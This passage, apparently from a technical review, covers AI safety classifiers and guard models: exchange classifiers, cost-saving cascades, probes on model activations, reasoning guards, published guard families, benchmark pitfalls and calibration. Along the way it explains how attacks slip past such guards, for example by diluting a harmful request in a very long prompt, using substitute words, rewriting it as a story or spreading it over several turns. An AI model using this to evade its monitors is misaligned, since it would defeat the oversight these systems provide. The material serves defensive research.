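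Early stopping also depends on the software around the classifier. During the human red-teaming programme, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised a flag, which briefly made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

### Reading both sides together

Separate input and output classifiers can both miss an attack. Some attacks scatter a request across a long, harmless-looking prompt, and others get the model to answer in substitute words that look innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues fixed much of this weakness with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to score the response in batches of tokens as it arrives.

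They expected classifying the whole exchange to help in two ways. The guarded model often pieces a scattered request back together as it answers, which makes the request easier to spot. Substitute words are also easier to decode when the classifier can see the prompt that introduced them. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

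Human attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per query as in the old one. However, they found only two, compared with about four expected at the old rate, so chance could explain the difference. The model reading the response was also larger in the new system. The old output classifier was smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the exchange classifier was a Haiku model that read the whole exchange, which increased compute by 50%. A Haiku-sized classifier reading only responses might have achieved part of the improvement.

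### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Most conversations are harmless, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

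$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Their first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If $c_2$ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier and its more efficient software accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade accounted for the rest.

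This saving can reduce recall, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches a share $r_1$ of attacks and the second catches a share $r_2$ of those it receives, the cascade's recall is $r_1 r_2$. If $r_1$ is 95%, recall cannot exceed 95% even with a perfect second stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their stored attacks. They could accept many false positives at that stage because the second classifier checks each one before the system refuses anything.

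### Probes on the guarded model

Because the first stage used most of the compute, the obvious next step was to replace it with a linear probe, which needs almost none. Training the probe is difficult because it must score every token, while each training conversation has only one label. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, so penalising the probe for giving those openings low scores would teach it to give ordinary text high scores.

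Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the penalty at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

If the average is −4 in a harmless opening and +3 in a later harmful passage, the harmful passage gets $e^7$, or about 1,100, times as much weight, so the opening hardly affects training. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the passage that the probe wrongly scores as most harmful, which discourages false alarms. Averaging and weighting each lowered attack success, and using both lowered it most.

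The probe was trained on labels from a larger classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. These were soft labels, which give a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. The soft labels do not explain the probe's success, since yes-or-no labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well. The number of layers (successive stages of the model's computation) that the probe read mattered much more than the type of label. It also mattered much more than the amount of data, once the probe had a quarter of the training set. A probe that read all the layers had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and probes that read fewer did consistently worse.

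The researchers compared the probe with separate classifiers on their stored attacks, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat can hide this difference.

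The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model than the small ones behind the separate classifiers, so its results don't show that a tiny model can match a large one. It adds little compute only because Claude Sonnet 4 is already running. A probe on a weaker guarded model might do much worse.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the Haiku classifier and the other separate classifier, even though that takes more compute. The Haiku classifier's ranking of attacks was less similar to the probe's than to the other classifier's, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier did almost as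 well.

The researchers then ran the probe on every exchange and used the average of the probe and classifier scores only for exchanges that the probe flagged. On the stored attacks, this system was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The final system has the same design, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Its probe sends about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. The formula for computation gives 0.055 for this system and 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

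| System | What reads the conversation | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One for the prompt, one for the response | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

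The production system refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but human attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often per query. In the probe experiments, a stored attack counts as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, even after harmful text has appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate attack success.

### Very long prompts

Anthropic's probe experiments cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, but some models accept prompts of a million. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this difference in length can make a probe useless. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers.

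The researchers trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, because the activations for very long ones take too much memory. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code. The table gives some of the results. The last column is an average over all the tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
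|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.5% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Probe, highest scores over all tokens | 6.0% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
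| Probe, highest average over a short window | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |

The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the result. If 50 tokens score +10 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead detects the harmful passage but causes more false alarms on long prompts. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

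The compromise in the last row averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single high-scoring token rarely triggers it, but a short harmful passage still can. Switching from the simplest probe design to the best reduced the typical error more than 13 times as much as choosing the best of 100 training runs.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem. A probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts, and 1.3% when trained on long ones too. However, adding the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

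Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over nearby tokens, so dilution should affect it less than it affects the simplest Google probe. It could still raise too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested a method from earlier Anthropic work that uses the highest value of a moving average. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. The probe they tested was trained more simply than the newer one in Anthropic's production system, so the result doesn't show that the newer probe fails, but it is a reason to test that probe on long prompts.

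### Where a cheap probe falls short

Google's best probes performed almost as well as its larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In Kramár and colleagues' table, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperformed every language model they tested. The uncertainty is wide enough that the three could be equally good. Flash Lite, the cheapest language model tested, did clearly worse, mainly because it missed more than half of the long attacks.

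Results varied widely by kind of attack, which the average doesn't show. The windowed probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and long attacks than Flash. But it missed about twice as many attacks rewritten as stories as Flash did, and it missed 26.3% of attacks that turned harmful over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. Flash also flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe, so its higher recall on these attacks may be partly due to a lower threshold for flagging.

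A possible explanation is that a probe does well when a short stretch of text makes the harm plain to the guarded model. The guarded model has to work out what a disguised prompt means in order to answer it, and a probe can use the result. Kramár and colleagues mention earlier work in which probes did better than language-model classifiers against attacks written in cipher. When the harm emerges only from a story or a series of turns, a separate language model can compare and interpret the parts, while a probe can only combine them with a simple calculation.

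Google's researchers also combined a probe and a language model in a cascade. The probe blocks prompts with very high scores, passes those with very low scores, and sends the rest to the language model. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In Anthropic's system, the second stage checks everything the probe scores above a threshold, so it can correct a false alarm even when the probe's score is very high. Neither design can catch an attack that the probe gives a very low score. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

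### Guards that write out their reasoning

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which gives them extra text to read. A well-known example is GuardReasoner, whose training data contains 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps in total, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Such guards do well on benchmarks, but they usually differ from other guards in more than the reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the reasoning helps.

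Two controlled comparisons gave conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. Sreedhar and colleagues held the base model and training examples constant and found that guards with reasoning did better, especially on difficult benchmarks. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same Llama model, with about 1.2 billion parameters, on GuardReasoner's data with and without the written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A different kind of model with 395 million parameters, which outputs labels directly, scored 82.90 using about a hundredth of the compute of a reasoning guard.

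Part of the disagreement may come from model size, since Sreedhar and colleagues used a base model several times larger. The choice of measure also matters. One of the benchmarks where they saw the greatest benefit was XSTest, which has many harmless requests that sound harmful. Chegini and colleagues tested a reasoning guard on the same benchmark. At its default threshold, the guard caught 97.4% of harmful responses and flagged 17.9% of harmless ones, but it caught no harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

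Na argues that the guard's verdict is usually settled before it starts to reason. A linear probe on the guard's activations could predict the verdict near the start of the reasoning, and regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs. But the regeneration test compares one piece of reasoning with another, so it would miss reasoning that reliably leads to the same mistake. Chegini and colleagues found signs of this. When they interrupted a guard at each step of its reasoning about a harmless prompt, its estimated probability of harm rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Average scores on other false positives rose similarly.

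At a 1% false-positive rate, telling a reasoning model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but reasoning still generally did worse than a direct verdict. In a related task, spotting answers that a source document does not support, averaging the scores with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both.

These experiments use standard benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the classifier. The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Haiku classifiers resisted held-out attacks better than a larger Claude model prompted to reason before its verdict. The Haiku classifiers' specialised training may explain this result more than the absence of reasoning does.

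A newer kind of guard keeps its reasoning in its activations and writes it out only when asked for an explanation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that such a guard ran about 23 times as fast as one that writes out its reasoning. The paper also reports that the guard, which was trained on WildGuard's data, still detected jailbreaks well on WildJailbreak, a separate set of stored prompts.

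## Published guard models and the benchmarks they report

An organisation that wants a safety classifier can download a guard model instead of training its own. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI have each released at least one, and their papers usually report that their own models outscore rival guards on benchmarks. Larger models in a family tend to score slightly higher than smaller ones, but the developers' main results do not show whether this advantage holds for disguised requests. Scores from different papers are often not comparable. For example, on one benchmark the same Google model scores 82 in Google's paper and 23 in IBM's.

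### The main families

Inan and colleagues at Meta built the first Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model, partly to keep running costs low. They took opening prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, had a Llama model write responses, and asked Meta's red team to label both. The guard receives a list of harm categories with each request. During training, the researchers sometimes removed the category that an example violated and changed its label to "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the listed categories.

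Google matched that amount of training data for its own guard, *ShieldGemma* (2024). Zeng, Liu and colleagues started with about 134,000 mostly synthetic texts and cut them to 15,000, favouring texts that differed from one another and were hard for an earlier Google model to classify. Three people labelled each text, and the team trained on 10,500 of them. ShieldGemma judges whether a text violates one written harm policy at a time, answering yes or no. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the text models.

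IBM focused more on jailbreaks. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) combined human labels with synthetic prompts disguised with 24 strategies, and added attacks found by automated search. After a first round of training, they sent people 1,000 examples that the model had rated almost equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Unlike the other guards in this group, Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is supported by the documents it cites.

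NVIDIA's first guards, Aegis-Guard Defensive and Aegis-Guard Permissive, were fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard, according to *ExpGuard*. NVIDIA's later Nemotron guards appear under several names. For example, *NExT-Guard* (2026) identifies the "NemoGuard-8B" in many comparison tables as Nemotron Safety Guard V2.

Among large companies' guards with published training-set sizes, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has by far the most training data. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team reports using over 1.19 million examples, more than 100 times as many as ShieldGemma. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a sample. The team wrote some harmful and harmless prompts in pairs with similar wording so that the guard could not rely on sentence structure.

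*TRACE* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no fixed list of harms, as a reasoning model that judges text by a policy the user supplies. *TRACE* also covers PolyGuard (unrelated to the benchmark Poly-Guard), a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI.

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, and a dash means no confirmed figure.

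| Family | Sizes | Base model | Training examples | Jailbreaks in training | What it classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 7B | Llama 2 | About 10,500 prompt-response pairs, labelled by Meta's red team | Not stated | Prompts, responses |
| Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 (Meta) | 8B; 1B and 8B; 12B | Llama 3; Llama 3.2 and 3.1; — | — | — | Prompts, responses |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 2 | 10,500, mostly synthetic, labelled by people | Adversarial prompts, no separate jailbreak set | Prompts, responses |
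| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7B | Mistral 7B | 86,759, mostly synthetic | Yes | Prompts, responses, refusals |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (IBM) | 2B, 8B | Granite 3.0 | About 10,000 pairs labelled by people, plus synthetic data | Yes | Prompts, responses, support from documents |
| Aegis-Guard (NVIDIA) | 7B, in two versions | Llama Guard | NVIDIA's public Aegis dataset | — | Prompts, responses |
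| Nemotron guards (NVIDIA) | 4B, 8B | Llama 3.1 for Safety Guard v3 | — | — | Prompts, responses |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Qwen3 | Over 1.19 million, from people and language models | Yes, as a category of prompt | Prompts, responses, refusals |
| PolyGuard (Carnegie Mellon and Allen Institute for AI) | 7B | Qwen2.5 | 1.91 million pairs in 17 languages | — | Prompts, responses, refusals |
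| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20B, 120B | gpt-oss | — | — | Text, under a policy the user writes |

Rao and colleagues released WildGuard's training data, but they list the data for the first two Llama Guard models as unreleased. Without that data, nobody outside Meta can check how many disguised prompts those models were trained on.

Guards released in 2026 vary more in design. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes guards with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters that explain their verdicts. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses a small encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs labels directly. Its F1 is competitive with that of guards 23 to 90 times as large. However, its developers want to make it less sensitive to harmless trigger words and better at recognising harmful requests framed as roleplay. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers several languages but checks only prompts.

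The design in *Safety Reconstructed* differs most from the others. It uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a text. An ordinary guard predicts the verdict from the response. This one can also predict the response from the verdict, and so compare how well the response fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe". The developers want the verdict to depend on the response itself, not on features of the prompt that often accompany harmful responses.

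IBM and NVIDIA have also updated their guard model families. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks both IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. NVIDIA partnered with Artificial Analysis to produce the ranking, which includes NVIDIA's own guards.

### What the benchmarks contain

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on guard models. They test different abilities, and only some of them include attempts at evasion.

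| Benchmark | What an item is | Who labelled it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | A synthetic prompt, plain or disguised, with a response | Three people per item, followed by a check with GPT-4 | Plain harm, evasion and over-blocking |
| HarmBench prompts | A harmful request | Its creators, who included only harmful requests | Plain harm |
| JailbreakBench | A stored jailbreak attempt or a harmless request | Depends on how researchers adapt it | Evasion |
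| ToxicChat | A real user's prompt to a chatbot demo in 2023 | People, by majority vote | Mostly plain harm |
| XSTest | A handwritten prompt, often harmless but alarming in its wording | Its creators | Over-blocking |
| OR-Bench | A request written by a language model, usually harmless but harmful-sounding | Language models | Over-blocking |

WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompt-response pairs from the same synthetic process as WildGuard's training data. Rao and colleagues measured agreement between the labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means they agreed about 78% of the time. The majority vote and later checks remove some of the noise from these disagreements, but a difference of one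 point between two guards on this test may mean very little.

HarmBench began as a test of whether chatbots resist jailbreaks, but guard developers often use only its 239 plain requests. These are all harmful, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends on recall $R$ alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

WildGuard's F1 of 98.9% therefore corresponds to a recall of 97.8%. ShieldGemma 9B's F1 of 60.6% in the Qwen Team's comparison corresponds to a recall of only 43%, because the formula makes low recall look better than it is.

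JailbreakBench was also designed to test chatbots, and using it to test classifiers requires deciding how to label the prompts. 0DIN, which sells a jailbreak classifier called SusFactor, used 100 harmless prompts and 338 stored attacks that had succeeded against a chatbot. It left out failed attacks because they may still contain harmful requests and so should not count as harmless.

ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts that people sent to the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023. Only about 7% of the test prompts are toxic. That makes it closer to real traffic than the other benchmarks, although its prompts, including the jailbreaks, are now more than three years old.

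XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that contain words common in dangerous requests, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Rao and colleagues also made a version with responses, which many developers use to test response classification, so a score labelled "XSTest" can refer to either prompt or response classification. IBM's paper lists 78 harmful and 368 harmless responses in the version with responses, while WildGuard's paper gives those two numbers the other way round.

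The main results for ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard include neither JailbreakBench nor OR-Bench. Developers mostly report how well their guards recognise harm and give much less evidence of how well the guards resist attack.

### Larger models in the same family

Google, IBM and Alibaba each tested several sizes of their guard models on the same data. The table gives scores out of 100. ShieldGemma's scores use the threshold that gave the highest F1 on each test, and Qwen3Guard's averages use the better of two settings on each benchmark.

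| Guard and test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, Google's own prompts, F1 | 82.5 (2B) | 82.8 (9B) | 83.0 (27B) |
| ShieldGemma, OpenAI Moderation, F1 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| ShieldGemma, ToxicChat, F1 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| Granite Guardian, pooled public tests, F1 | 67.4 (2B) | not offered | 75.8 (8B) |
| Granite Guardian, pooled public tests, AUROC | 78.2 | not offered | 87.1 |
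| Qwen3Guard, English prompts, average F1 | 88.1 (0.6B) | 89.3 (4B) | 90.0 (8B) |
| Qwen3Guard, English responses, average F1 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, prompts in many languages, average F1 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, responses in many languages, average F1 | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

The largest ShieldGemma model is more than 13 times the size of the smallest, but the differences in performance are small and inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues conclude only that the larger models generalise slightly better to outside benchmarks. Granite Guardian improved much more with size. Its large model had much higher precision than its small one, which means it wrongly flagged less than half as many harmless items. It did not catch more harm at the default threshold, where Padhi and colleagues report a recall of 73.5% for the large model and 74.7% for the small one.

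Qwen3Guard's results suggest that model size matters more for multilingual prompts than for English ones. The largest model beat the smallest by 10.2 points on multilingual prompts but by only 1.9 on English prompts, partly because some English tests have become too easy to reveal a difference. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model, in its stricter setting, scored about 99 on HarmBench and on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts.

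*YuFeng-XGuard* reports a similar gain with size on a multilingual test, from 83.6 to 88.4. In the same comparison, Qwen3Guard's score rose with size from 82.6 to 87.1 in its looser setting but fell from 79.9 to 78.9 in its stricter one, so the apparent benefit of size depends on the setting.

None of these comparisons separates disguised prompts from plain ones. The closest, WildGuardTest, mixes the two. On that benchmark, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 87.7 and the largest 88.9 in the stricter setting, and 85.1 and 85.6 in the looser one. A gain of about one point from a model 13 times as large is little evidence that size helps against disguise. Even if the gain is real, it could come entirely from the plain prompts.

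The Qwen Team reports two WildGuardTest scores for the middle model, which further complicates the comparison. The score is 85.6 in the main table and 88.4 in a later table that appears to describe the same model and setting. If the higher score is correct, the middle model's average on English prompts rises from 89.3 to 89.7, which more than halves the gap between it and the largest model.

A newer and larger guard can also do worse than its predecessor. In the Qwen Team's tests on English prompts, Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) averaged 75.9, while Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) averaged 79.4. The two models differ in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap.

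Rao and colleagues reported results for disguised and plain prompts separately, for guards from several developers. On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 2 scored about 14 points higher than the first Llama Guard on disguised prompts and 15 points higher on plain ones. The newer guard was better at recognising harm, but it still scored almost 40 points lower on disguised prompts than on plain ones, as the first had.

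### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

A guard trained under one harm policy can lose points on a benchmark that follows another, even when it applies its own policy perfectly. If a developer counts requests for sexual stories about adults as harmful and the benchmark counts them as harmless, the benchmark will record a false positive each time the guard flags one.

The Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in use. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a higher proportion of safe examples and the other with a higher proportion of unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked an example as controversial when the pair's labels differed. In early tests, doubling the share of safe examples had made a guard more permissive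 about borderline content, so the mix of training labels can shift a guard's operating point even if the threshold stays the same.

Qwen3Guard users can treat controversial content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). This choice affects benchmark scores much more than model size does. For the largest model, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset.

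Reporting the better setting for each benchmark also raises Qwen3Guard's average. The largest model averages 90.0 on English prompts that way, but 86.2 in the strict setting alone and 86.3 in the loose one. PolyGuard, which has only one setting, averages 87.0. Reporting the better setting makes sense for customers who know which policy applies, since they can choose the setting that matches it. It is less fair as a ranking, because the other guards have only one score per benchmark.

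The disagreement is greater for prompts than for responses. The Qwen Team suspects that some benchmark creators would let a borderline prompt through and rely on the chatbot to answer it safely, while others would block it. Judging a response requires less guesswork because the content is already there.

NVIDIA's two Aegis guards show the practical effect of a stricter policy. Rao and colleagues put several guards in front of an open chat model and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts. GPT-4 judged whether the system complied or refused.

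| Guard | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The defensive version let through less than half as many harmful prompts as the permissive one, but it caused more than four times as many refusals of harmless prompts. WildGuard did best on both measures, with only one harmless prompt refused. But the test prompts came from WildJailbreak, and Rao and colleagues produced that collection's disguises with the same method used for WildGuard's training data.

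### Thresholds, measures and subsets

Google and IBM both tested ShieldGemma on OpenAI Moderation, a public set of 1,680 texts in eight categories of harm. Google reports an F1 of 82.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model, and IBM reports 23.4%.

Two choices explain most of the difference. Google used the threshold that maximized F1 on the test, while IBM used the model's ordinary yes-or-no verdict. Google also asked the model about each of the benchmark's own harm categories and combined the answers, while IBM asked only about "dangerous content", which may not have covered hate speech and sexual content. The threshold cannot explain the whole difference, because IBM's AUROC for the model, which does not depend on a threshold, was also a modest 0.721.

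Both figures are correct, but IBM's measures how one narrow instruction performs without adjustment, while Google's measures what the model could achieve with the ideal threshold. Choosing that threshold requires labelled data like the test set. A customer's result would probably fall between the two.

Later papers can also reuse these figures. In the Qwen Team's table, ShieldGemma's scores on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat match Google's exactly for both models listed, so the team probably copied them. If so, the table compares ShieldGemma at its best threshold with other models at their default settings.

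Results reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. IBM used only the 2,853 ToxicChat prompts that people had labelled, and counted a prompt as harmful if it was either toxic or a jailbreak. By that count, about 12.7% of the prompts were harmful, compared with roughly 7% in the full test set. A guard with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both versions would have an F1 of about 65% on the full set and 75% on IBM's subset, because precision rises when harmful prompts are more common. On a test set that was half harmful, its F1 would be 86%.

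Artificial Analysis reduced some of these problems by running many guards on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It states that it did the analysis independently, despite the partnership with NVIDIA. The harm policy still differed between guards. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and the Nemotron models used their developers' instructions, but Artificial Analysis wrote its own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Part of any difference in results may therefore come from how well it wrote those policies. It also gave ShieldGemma a policy broader than the categories Google advertises.

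The ranking gives equal weight to the F1 on each dataset, so one of XSTest's 450 prompts counts for roughly 11 times as much as one of ToxicChat's 5,083. Artificial Analysis reasonably chose this weighting to stop ToxicChat from dominating the average, but the ranking therefore partly reflects how guards handle a small set of handwritten prompts. The ranking also covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well guards judge responses.

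### Training data that resembles the test

Developers draw on a few public sources for both training and testing. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian all use Anthropic's prompts about harmlessness in some form. According to Padhi and colleagues, NVIDIA's Aegis test set also comes from this data, as do many of the prompts in BeaverTails, a common test of response classification. Even if developers did not train the guards on the exact test items, they trained them on requests in the same style.

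Similarly, Rao and colleagues based some of WildGuard's harmless prompts on the ten categories in XSTest, and Padhi and colleagues used those categories, with examples, to generate theirs. This probably makes both guards better at handling alarming words in harmless requests, but it also means that XSTest no longer tests how they handle an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt.

0DIN's results suggest that a guard's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the choice of test. In its tests, WildGuard wrongly flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardTest, which comes from WildGuard's own developers, and 45% of those in JailbreakBench. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though JailbreakBench has only 100 harmless prompts. Different harm policies could explain part of it, as could WildGuard's familiarity with the style of WildGuardTest. 0DIN also has a commercial interest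 in showing weaknesses in rival guards.

The company also retrained SusFactor, which has 560 million parameters, without 3,426 attacks that security researchers had submitted to its bug bounty programme. Those attacks made up 5% of the 68,935 training examples. Without them, SusFactor missed 77.5% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, up from 12.1%. Its AUROC on that test, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 0.954 to 0.733. On WildGuardTest, AUROC fell much less, from 0.878 to 0.800. 0DIN attributes the smaller drop to the remaining training data, which included 40,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. A developer who tested only on WildGuardTest would not have seen that the guard had nearly stopped detecting several kinds of attack.

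### How far to trust a guard's confidence

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters to anyone who uses the confidence scores to decide what to block and what to send to a human reviewer.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

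$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 76% are right, and 200 with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. The error is $0.8 \times 19 + 0.2 \times 5$, or about 16 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guards on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 16.1%. The first Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. On responses, MD-Judge, which classifies only responses, had the lowest average error, at 11.4%. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most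 of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence, including many that were wrong.

Calibration was worse for prompts than for responses when the prompts contained jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the prompt more than they change the response, which fits the advantage Anthropic's output classifier had on unfamiliar disguises.

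An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of WildGuard's verdicts were correct. Even if it had been completely certain of every verdict, its calibration error would have been at most 13.4%, which is lower than the reported error. If the two reported figures describe the same verdicts, much of the error must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Some of the jailbreaks it caught may therefore have scored only just above the threshold, and a developer who raised the threshold to reduce false positives could miss them.

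Calibration also depends on which chatbot wrote the response. Llama Guard 3's calibration error ranged from 17.1% on one model's responses to 36.5% on another's. A developer who checks a guard's calibration with one chatbot would need to check it again after switching to another chatbot.

Two simple corrections helped in the study. Temperature scaling, which worked better for responses, divides the guard's raw score $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning it into a probability, $\sigma(z/T)$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes about 81%. Contextual calibration, which worked better for prompts, estimates the guard's bias towards one label on inputs with no content and corrects for it. This method doesn't need labelled examples.

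For a guard with two labels, one correction rescales all the scores and the other shifts them all by the same amount, so neither changes their order. Better calibration can help a developer choose a sensible threshold, but it cannot raise recall at a fixed false-positive rate and therefore cannot make the guard itself harder to evade.

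## Independent comparisons of guard models under attack

Outside researchers have found that small changes to a harmful request get it past most released guard models. But they rank the guards differently, and the same guard looks most dependable by one study's measure and weakest by another's. The evidence that smaller guards are more robust mostly leaves out how often each guard flags harmless text.

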